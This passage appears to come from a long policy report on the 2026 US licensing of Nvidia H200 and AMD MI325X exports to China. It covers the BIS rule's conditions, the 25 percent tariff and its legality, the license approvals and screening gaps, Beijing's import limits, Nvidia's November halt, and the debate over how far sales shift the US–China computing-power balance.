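BIS can check the Chinese side of the calculation against export filings. The American side is harder to check, because many chips reach their users through server makers and Nvidia may not know where each one ended up. Since January 2026, importers have had to use special customs codes when they claim that chips meant for American use are exempt from the new tariff, which gives the government a partial cross-check. It has no such record for 2024 and 2025, when much of the American total probably built up.

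### Testing in the United States

Before every export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires that the laboratory be headquartered in the United States, not be controlled by companies from China or other D:5 countries, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. The laboratory measures TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS, which can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

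This is the easiest condition to verify, but it guards against a fairly unlikely problem, since Nvidia has little reason to pass off a stronger chip as an H200. A reseller might try to hide Blackwell chips in a licensed shipment, and testing could catch that. But the rule lets the laboratory test only a sample, and BIS set no minimum sample size. If a shipment of 1,000 chips included 10 stronger ones and the laboratory tested 50 at random, it would miss all 10 about 60 percent of the time.

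In December, the White House described a "security review" by US officials. The January rule gave the job to private laboratories. BIS announced that testing would verify both security and performance, but the laboratories' listed duties cover only performance. The government seems unlikely to have required every shipment to cross the Pacific just for a performance test.

### Customers, remote users and military use

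The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale, and neither listed companies nor military users may have remote access to the chips. The exporter can check names against US government lists and ask questions about an unfamiliar buyer, but it has no practical way to see what an approved buyer runs on the chips a year later.

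BIS deals with remote access mainly through the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures, which check the identity and business of the buyer's own customers. The exporter must obtain a description of these procedures and submit it to BIS. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures in its introduction to the rule, but the certification requires only the description. BIS can refuse a license if the procedures look weak, though a good description does not ensure that the buyer will follow the procedures.

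Exporters must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are based there. This was a new use of licensing. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing capacity is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS could still require exporters to disclose the renters as a condition of licensing the hardware. For a large Chinese cloud company, though, the list could run to thousands of names and would soon be out of date, and BIS set no date for updating it.

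The most surprising condition covers models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer such a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing any model it had trained on licensed H200s. Military users may not have even indirect remote access to such a model, although a Chinese officer could presumably use an ordinary chatbot through a personal account. These conditions reflect the fact that a trained model can be as useful to an army as the chip, but they would be very hard to enforce because outsiders usually can't tell which chips trained a model.

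### No location verification

The rule does not require exporters or buyers to verify where the chips are after delivery. The exporter describes the buyer's physical security in its application, and the laboratory examines the chips before they leave the United States. BIS did not require tracking features, regular location reports or inspections after delivery, although it can add such terms to individual licenses.

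The rule's omission of location features matters even though H200s can be in China legally, because a license covers a particular buyer. An H200 that moves from an approved company's data center to a military institute in the same city has been diverted. The AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location features six months earlier, and the rule would have been a natural place to try them, since BIS was setting the terms of sale and the chips had to pass through an American laboratory anyway.

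### Sales that BIS still presumes to refuse

BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips at or above either ceiling, including data-center Blackwell chips such as the B200, and for sales to other D:5 countries or to Chinese-owned companies outside China. An application to supply H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Hangzhou gets case-by-case review, while one for the same company's data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. BIS did not explain the difference, which is odd because US officials can generally inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that sales to Chinese-owned companies' sites outside China still need a license, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

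The easier policy also applies only to exports from the United States, not to shipments from third countries or transfers within China, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. An approved buyer that wants to pass its H200s to another Chinese company would need a new license, which BIS would review with a presumption of denial. That presumption is a sensible protection against diversion, but it also applies to an H200 flown directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, even if BIS would consider approving the same buyer for a chip that went through the United States first.

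### The 25 percent tariff

The detour lets the government collect its share. On January 14, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips starting January 15, the day the BIS rule took effect. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

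For an H200, the steps are:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The exporter brings it into the United States for testing and pays customs 25 percent of its declared value. On a chip declared at $30,000, an illustrative price, that is $7,500.
3. The laboratory certifies the chip.
4. The exporter ships it to the licensed buyer in China.

A company that imports goods and then re-exports them can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund known as drawback. Trump ruled out drawback for these chips; otherwise the government would have had to return nearly all of the duty once they left for China. BIS's rule also prevents exporters from avoiding the duty by testing chips in a foreign trade zone, where companies can store and process goods before paying duty, and then sending them on. It requires testing in the "customs territory of the United States", which under American law excludes those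 zones.

The tariff proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that help the domestic supply chain. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips for customers outside the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

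It also covers only two narrow bands of performance:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | over 14,000 and under 17,500 | over 4,500 and under 5,000 | H200 |
| Second band | over 20,800 and under 21,100 | over 5,800 and under 6,200 | MI325X |

Nvidia's older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but a memory bandwidth of only about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it fits neither band. But it is below both of BIS's ceilings. An exporter could apply to sell H100s to China under the January rule and owe nothing under this proclamation.

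### Whether the tariff solves the legal problem

Critics had objected to the H20 payment as both an export tax and a license fee. The administration answers that the 25 percent charge is an import tariff, which customs collects under a different law, Section 232. That at least gives the charge a published legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court allowed import charges under Section 232 in 1976. In February 2026, the Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not authorize tariffs, and it pointed to Section 232 as a law that does.

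Section 232 is for adjusting imports, but most of these imports would not exist without the government's own testing rule. Trump accepted a finding that AI chip imports threaten national security when they don't help build the American supply chain, yet BIS requires companies to import H200s that will go straight on to China. The Congressional Research Service observes that critics could see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The timing also supports this criticism, because Trump announced the 25 percent figure two weeks before the Commerce Secretary delivered the report that recommended it.

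The new design may even have weakened the government's constitutional position. The government could argue that the Export Clause did not cover H20s shipped directly from Asia, but as Dong points out, H200s bound for China must now be shipped from the United States. The Supreme Court has struck down a tax on marine insurance for export shipments because the insurance was an integral part of exporting, even though the tax was not on the goods themselves. A compulsory test before export looks at least as integral. The tariff's reach to chips for customers in other foreign countries doesn't help the government either, because a charge that exempts goods for domestic use and falls on goods for foreign customers looks very much like an export tax.

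The government's best reply is that the tariff and the licenses do not match exactly. A chip made in the United States and sold to China would avoid the tariff, and importers may owe it on some chips for American use. Dong writes that the exemptions cover all chips for US data centers, but the annex to the proclamation defines a US data center as one with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI work. An established company importing H200s for a 40-megawatt site might well owe the duty, unless another exemption applied. The government could also point out that a license for H100s would bring no charge. These mismatches make the tariff look a little more like a genuine import measure, but its two bands fit the two chips named in the BIS rule so closely that a judge might conclude it is not one.

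The ban on license fees is probably the harder obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court appears to have interpreted it. Trump connected the payment to the permission, saying that the government was allowing the exports but "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value". A court would probably find that the tariff is a fee for the license if it looked at how the arrangement works in practice. It might uphold the tariff if it considered only the form of each document, particularly if it deferred to the president on national security.

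A court may never have to choose, because the exporters that pay still have little reason to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for its records, not an end to the arrangement. Dong argues that competitors, cloud companies, US chip buyers and states that lose corporate tax revenue could sue the government. A suit by American buyers whose orders arrive late would be especially awkward for Nvidia, which must certify to BIS that exports to China will not delay US orders.

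## H200 licenses in practice: approvals, deliveries and the November 2026 halt

By May 11, 2026, BIS had licensed exporters to send 879,868 advanced AI chips to companies in China. By late October, Nvidia had probably sold at most about a seventh of that number in China, mainly because the Chinese government was restricting imports. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

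### What BIS approved

License applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows their release when secrecy would go against the national interest. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used that power on November 19, 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 of them.

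The exact number requested was 3,444,160, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which cites a BIS summary dated May 11. The approvals came from 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each, and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The committee highlighted four buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
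| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |

The other buyers included ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the online retailer JD.com. Even if every approved chip were an H200, the weaker of the two models, their combined TPP would equal that of about 5.9 million H20s. Approving that much computing power is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of denying it to adversaries, though the approvals add to China's computing power only if the chips arrive.

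BIS approved about one in four of the chips requested, but that ratio is weak evidence of careful screening. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon took it as a sign that the agency was not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But companies that expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need, and on December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Under the January rule's 50 percent cap, Nvidia and AMD could have sold all 3.4 million requested chips only if they had shipped nearly 6.9 million of the same two models to American customers. That is probably far more than they had shipped, so the cap alone could have forced a large cut, whatever BIS thought of the buyers.

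BIS may not have refused licenses for all of the remaining 2.6 million chips. It can return an application without a decision, for example because information is missing, and some applications may still have been under review in May.

### How BIS screened buyers

All four buyers in the table are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, but that list does not by itself stop a company from buying American chips. The January rule excludes companies on BIS's Entity List, along with military end users, a term that covers armed forces and organizations whose work is meant to support military uses. BIS could therefore approve Alibaba under the rule if it concluded that the company would not use the chips for the military.

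The Defense Department added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, Bloomberg Law reported. BIS therefore could not have found those names on the list, but Defense helps review license applications and may well have had its evidence before it published the names. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by Inquisitr, said the approvals called into question whether Commerce had carried out "any serious national security review". Mast had been more confident in January, when he told colleagues that under the rule BIS would approve no chips "if there is a military end user", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026).

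The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". The sellers appear to have assigned this rating themselves, and a seller is unlikely to call its customer a smuggling risk. Because the rating never varies, it doesn't help BIS decide which applications to examine more closely.

At least one approval looks careless. BIS allowed a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200s into servers. New York Times reporters then visited its registered address, in a new industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, and found an empty gray shell with wires hanging in place of lights. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, which was only 17 months old. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) describe the visit in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their investigation.

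Its founder, Li Bin, has links to Wise Road, an investment firm under US sanctions, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same investigation. A second licensed company, Maginfra, shares patents and staff with Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. The reporters found Maginfra's office empty too.

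An empty office doesn't prove that a company diverts chips, since a business can register at one address and work at another. Mast went further and called both companies "fake". Even if both are real, the screening was clearly weak. A company that assembles servers receives the chips before the final customer does, so it is well placed to divert them. A new company with no record will also pass any check that only compares names with the Entity List. A visit before approval, which BIS calls a pre-license check, would have raised the obvious questions. The plan's suggestion of more end-use checks referred to visits of this kind.

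### The pressure to approve

On the day the committee released the records, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up approvals of H200 sales. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

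Commerce can legally approve a license over another department's objection. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review applications, and a committee handles cases where they disagree with Commerce. The committee's chair, a Commerce official, can overrule the majority. A department that still objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which decides by vote, and eventually to the president. If the report is accurate, the important question is whether the objecting departments had a real chance to appeal or gave up because they knew what the White House wanted.

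The report may also concern different licenses from those in the committee's records. The records end in May, but "recent months" in a November article suggests the summer and fall. Nvidia said the review and licensing process took more than half a year, so BIS may well have kept approving licenses after May.

The Commerce Department responded to the release of the records by saying that the January rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants who want case-by-case review, J News Network reported. A BIS spokesperson added that several agencies are consulted on licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. Neither statement explains how New Matrix passed the review, and neither contradicts the report about Kessler, because BIS can consult a department and then overrule it.

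### Beijing's restrictions

For months after Trump's announcement, no H200s shipped to China. On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The committee later released decision records that mark the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped". Kessler gave the first official confirmation of shipments at a hearing on July 14, as Legis1 notes, but he said there had been "very few".

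By then the main obstacle was Chinese government approval. Buyers need permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, which considers each purchase separately. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. The total might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May. For inference, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

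This division makes sense for China, where officials worry about depending on American technology and inference is the larger and steadier market for domestic chipmakers to grow in. Chinese chips are furthest behind in training, which is also where the H200 is closest to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The division is less reassuring for Washington, because a small number of H200s used entirely for training could contribute disproportionately to China's best models.

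ByteDance and Tencent received the first substantial deliveries in the summer, about 10,000 chips each, according to an August Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to the same report. The committee's records show a higher number approved for Tencent, perhaps because they include its subsidiaries. Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong instead.

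Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing still had not approved imports on a large scale. One source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, and three said that small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Hong Kong doesn't have enough spare electricity to run all the waiting chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

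Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

Some of the demand has moved to weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with US export rules. At list prices the orders were worth over $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in China in its best quarter. The H200 was therefore only one of the Nvidia products Chinese companies could buy, and perhaps not the largest by value.

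### Whether the figures fit together

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. The company has not disclosed how many chips it sold, so any estimate depends on the assumed price per chip.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was offering the H200 to Chinese customers for about $27,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. A much higher price comes from a Chinese university's procurement result of October 21, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). That was a resale price in a market with a severe shortage, so Nvidia almost certainly charged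 less. It does give a useful lower bound of about 37,000 chips. The main quantities are:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested by May 2026 | 3,444,160 |
| Approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Limit reportedly considered by Beijing | under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's $2.4 billion at $27,000 per chip | about 89,000 |
| Nvidia's $2.4 billion at $65,000 per chip | about 37,000 |
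| Reported deliveries to large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

The revenue and the deliveries are broadly consistent. If "several" companies means four or five, they received 40,000 to 50,000 chips, which is within the range. At Nvidia's reported price, the revenue would imply about 40,000 more chips. Those might be in Hong Kong data centers or with smaller buyers, and some of the revenue may have come from other Hopper products.

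The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with the quarter's sales. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times those sales, so customers cannot have bought most of them. Nvidia is the most likely owner. The Financial Times reported in August that the company was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, though it did not say they were in Hong Kong.

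If the chips are in Hong Kong, it's not clear how they got there. US export rules treat the city as part of China. To use the January rule, Nvidia would therefore have had to bring the chips through the United States and pay the 25 percent tariff on a huge stock without firm buyers. That would have been strange while Beijing was blocking imports. The figure of 600,000 comes from only two unnamed people. They may be right about the size of the stock but wrong about how much had already reached Hong Kong.

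This uncertainty makes the government's revenue uncertain too. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would raise $600 million. Sales in the previous quarter were under $890 million, which adds at most about $220 million, and there were few or no sales before that. The tariff could therefore have raised at most about $820 million on the chips Nvidia had sold by October 25. The amount could be much lower, because the value declared at import may be less than what the Chinese customer pays. Any AMD sales would add to the total.

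If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong went through US customs, the duty on them, at a price of $27,000 each, would add about $4 billion to the maximum revenue. Selling every chip that BIS had approved by May would have brought in about $5.9 billion in duty at the same price. The Treasury could resolve the uncertainty by publishing what it has collected, but the sales figures suggest that the administration has received only a small part of what the licenses made possible.

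### The November halt

Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors on November 17 that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". The company's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. She did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

A shortage of licenses is an unlikely reason for the halt, since Nvidia's sales came to a small fraction of the approvals even at the lower price. Beijing's restrictions are a better explanation, and Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, blamed them for the limited sales. But they had been in place all year, and Nvidia stopped right after what was easily its best quarter for licensed sales. Unless Beijing tightened them again without announcing it, something else probably contributed.

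The obvious possible explanation for the halt is domestic politics. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, the New York Times had published its investigation of New Matrix ten days earlier, and Congress was examining the company's business in China. The board had set up a national security committee. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His statement is the closest Nvidia came to giving a reason. It would fit a decision to end a small, controversial business before someone else did. Rasgon described H200 sales to China as "a rounding error", so the halt cost little for a company of Nvidia's size.

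Nvidia repeated on November 19, after the committee released the records, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It does not appear to have announced a resumption since, including after Huang returned as chief executive on November 23. AMD has said only that it complies with US export law. The halt was Nvidia's decision, and BIS has left the January rule in place. BIS licenses normally last four years, so Nvidia could probably resume shipping without new ones if Beijing let the chips in.

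## The dispute over selling H200 chips, and the response in Congress

After the November halt, policymakers still disagreed over whether the United States should sell H200s to China at all. For years, Republicans and Democrats had broadly agreed that China should not have advanced AI chips. The administration now argues that selling China some of them serves American interests better. Many members of both parties disagree, and by early December 2026 they were close to limiting the sales by law.

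### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, makes an argument similar to Nvidia's earlier one for the H20, that strict controls help Chinese chipmakers. He also holds that the United States keeps some leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

The theory relies heavily on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to do that. Huawei then loses revenue, and fewer engineers use its software and find its faults. In July 2025, while defending H20 sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more crudely that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

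Lutnick and BIS's Jeffrey Kessler also stress that the sales come with conditions. Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" detailed license terms. Jensen Huang has long said that income from China helps pay for Nvidia's research. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he argued that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government permits the sales (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

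The sales have some support outside the government and the industry. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Hsu calls the decision sensible, arguing that denying China individual chips is less important strategically than it once was. He thinks data centers, electricity and speed of deployment will matter more.

### The case against

Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized BIS's screening, is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. He writes in a CFR analysis that US policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI, and that the H200 decision effectively ended that policy. He considers chip controls the only US policy capable of slowing China's progress. If he's right, Hsu's argument is weaker. Electricity is at least as much of a constraint in the United States as in China, so if power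 supply decided the contest, Washington would have more reason to keep its advantage in chips.

McGuire's other main point is that weaker chips add up. He told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what matters is total computing power, the quality of the chips multiplied by their number. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, similarly argued that the important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand chips of the H200's class or several million. An advantage in computing power compounds because companies need it to train models, serve customers and test new methods, and better products bring in money for more chips.

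Critics also doubt that sales would make China dependent on American chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said in June 2026 that China "will buy what it can and steal the rest" (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026). On this view, Chinese companies will buy both American and Chinese chips while they are short of both, and drop the American ones when they can.

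American AI developers disagree with chipmakers about exporting H200s to China, partly for commercial reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He may well believe it, but Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers that would benefit from the chips, and Nvidia would benefit from selling them.

### How many chips it takes to change the balance

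The Institute for Progress modeled how chip exports would affect the US lead over China in computing power from chips produced in 2026. It estimated that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much as China. The lower figure is based on the speed of Blackwell chips with 8-bit numbers and the higher one on their speed with 4-bit numbers, which they process faster. Unrestricted H200 exports would cut the lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China bought and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

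BIS never allowed unrestricted exports. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could permit the export of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. Khawam estimates nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, or roughly twice China's expected output. The estimates differ mainly on China's own production, for which the implied figure is about 250,000 H200-equivalents in the Institute's estimate and 450,000 in Khawam's.

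The difference matters because the effect of a sale depends on what China already has. If China produces D H200-equivalents in a year and imports N more, its new computing power rises by a factor of 1 + N/D. The US lead falls by the same factor, assuming that American customers get as many chips as before:

| H200s reaching China in a year | Increase if China makes 250,000 | Increase if China makes 450,000 |
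|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 (upper estimate of Nvidia's sales by late October 2026) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 200,000 (limit reportedly considered by Beijing) | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 879,868 (approved by BIS by May 2026) | 4.5 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 million | 9.0 times | 5.4 times |

The last row is close to what the Institute for Progress expected China to buy in a year if there were no restrictions, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

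A 21-fold US lead would shrink to between 5-fold and 7-fold if every approved chip arrived, but only to between 14-fold and 17-fold on the upper estimate of actual sales. The critics were therefore right that BIS had approved enough chips to change the balance, though sales so far have changed it only modestly. The institute's worst case, a 1.2-fold lead, looks unlikely. Reducing a 21-fold lead that far would take more than 4 million H200s on the lower estimate of Chinese output, unless China's purchases also took chips away from American buyers. Chinese demand might be close to that number, since companies had asked BIS for 3.4 million chips by May, but the January rule's cap would not allow that many sales.

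These ratios leave out chips that China already had, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting them would make the licensed H200s a smaller share of the total. But a national ratio may not show what one laboratory could do with a large share of the chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the largest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips. Even 120,000 H200s could support a very large training run if one company had most of them.

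### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

In CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still equal only about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

For Huawei to make five times as many chips and still drop from 5 percent to 2 percent, Nvidia's annual output of computing power would have to grow at least twelvefold in two years. That is a strong assumption, but Huawei's share would still be small under a weaker one. If Nvidia's output grew only fourfold and Huawei's chips got no better, Huawei would reach about 6 percent.

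China's shortage is better measured against its own demand, however, than against Nvidia's worldwide output, which it doesn't need to match. According to published specifications, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three quarters of the H200's. Two million of them would equal about 1.5 million H200s, not far below the demand the Institute for Progress expected. If McGuire's generous figure for 2026 were accurate, Huawei's output would fill much of the gap. The H200s would also matter less, since 879,868 of them would raise China's new computing power by less than 60 percent. The case against the sales is strongest if Huawei produces far less than McGuire's figure, and the lower estimates of Chinese output suggest that it does.

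Chips can also perform worse than their specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* reports an estimate that the 910C has about 60 percent of the inference performance of the H100, which itself has less memory bandwidth than the H200. Huawei seems to be compensating with faster connections between chips, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. This helps with large clusters but takes more chips and power to do the same work.

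Evidence from China also supports the premise that the country is short of computing power. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, found that authoritative commentary openly acknowledges a gap in high-end computing power. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, and named the shortage as the main reason. A company executive has an interest in asking for more chips, but by October buyers were also paying about three times the previous year's price for an H200 server.

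This weakens the claim that American sales take business from Huawei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, most H200 sales fill orders that Huawei could not have filled. The sales might still push down Huawei's prices, and they could take customers from it later, when it has more capacity. The claim is therefore stronger over the long term, but Chinese buyers get the computing power immediately.

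### What Beijing's refusal means for dependence

China's government discouraged purchases of the H20, told companies to pause H200 orders after Trump's announcement, and later kept most licensed H200s out. These actions conflict with the dependence argument's assumption that China would let itself become dependent. Khawam notes that the government also reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones, which is close to the critics' prediction that Chinese companies would buy both.

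Chinese officials have described their aims in much the same way. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes self-reliance in chips as a national strategy under Xi Jinping. A better product from Nvidia is unlikely to change that strategy.

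McGuire called Beijing's refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. This was plausible early in 2026, when companies were so short of chips that any import would have helped. By November it was a weaker explanation, because large numbers of licensed chips were still held up and Trump was still refusing to sell Blackwell. Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the delay better, especially since Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and limited H200s to training.

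The refusal supports one part of Sacks's theory. Beijing would have little reason to ration American chips unless it thought free sales would hurt Huawei, so he was probably right about how an open market would work. But he was wrong to expect China to leave the market open. Because Beijing rations imports, the United States gets little of the Chinese dependence it wanted, and China chooses the uses where American chips help it most.

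The threat to cut off supply would have given the United States limited leverage in any case, because chips already in Chinese data centers keep working after sales stop. Each time the United States cuts off sales, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies also have more reason to prepare for the next cutoff.

### Revenue and the frontier

The sales have contributed little to American research. In their best quarter, Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion, less than 3 percent of its data-center revenue if that revenue was near the previous quarter's level. Selling all 879,868 approved chips at the reported $27,000 would have brought in about $24 billion, or roughly 7 percent of a year's data-center revenue at the same rate. That is a substantial sum, but much of it might not have been additional revenue, because when factories are short of capacity, Nvidia can use the same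 capacity to make chips for other customers. The clear exception is its existing stock of H200s, which it cannot turn into other chips.

The H200 is behind the US frontier, but it was better than anything Huawei was producing in quantity when Trump approved its sale. Nvidia says its newest server, with 72 Blackwell chips, runs some models ten times as well as servers with H200s. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a more useful standard than whether a chip is behind the frontier. It would allow only chips that match the best ones widely available from Chinese makers, and limit the number according to the two countries' relative computing power. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of every advance in US chip design. By that standard, the H200 was too powerful, with about a third more TPP than Huawei's 910C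 and 50% more memory bandwidth. The H20, with a fifth of the 910C's TPP but more memory bandwidth, would have been much harder to judge.

### Licensed sales and the plan's aim

None of the plan's recommendations covers chip licensing, so the dispute is about the plan's stated aim of denying adversaries advanced computing power. The administration's defenders say a government can decide what to sell and still strictly punish everyone who sells without permission. Weapons exports work this way, and people don't generally see a licensed arms sale as inconsistent with prosecuting arms smugglers.

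That comparison reconciles the H200 sales with the plan only if "advanced" computing power means just the newest chips, or if "denying" it means denying it to those who have no license. The first reading is possible, since the plan names no chip and came out just after the H20 deal. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton used it after the December hearing, when he told Newsweek that America's "most advanced chips" must go to American innovators and that this policy was "not new". But the plan refers to advanced AI compute, without the word "most", and BIS still lists the H200 among the advanced computing items that need a license for China.

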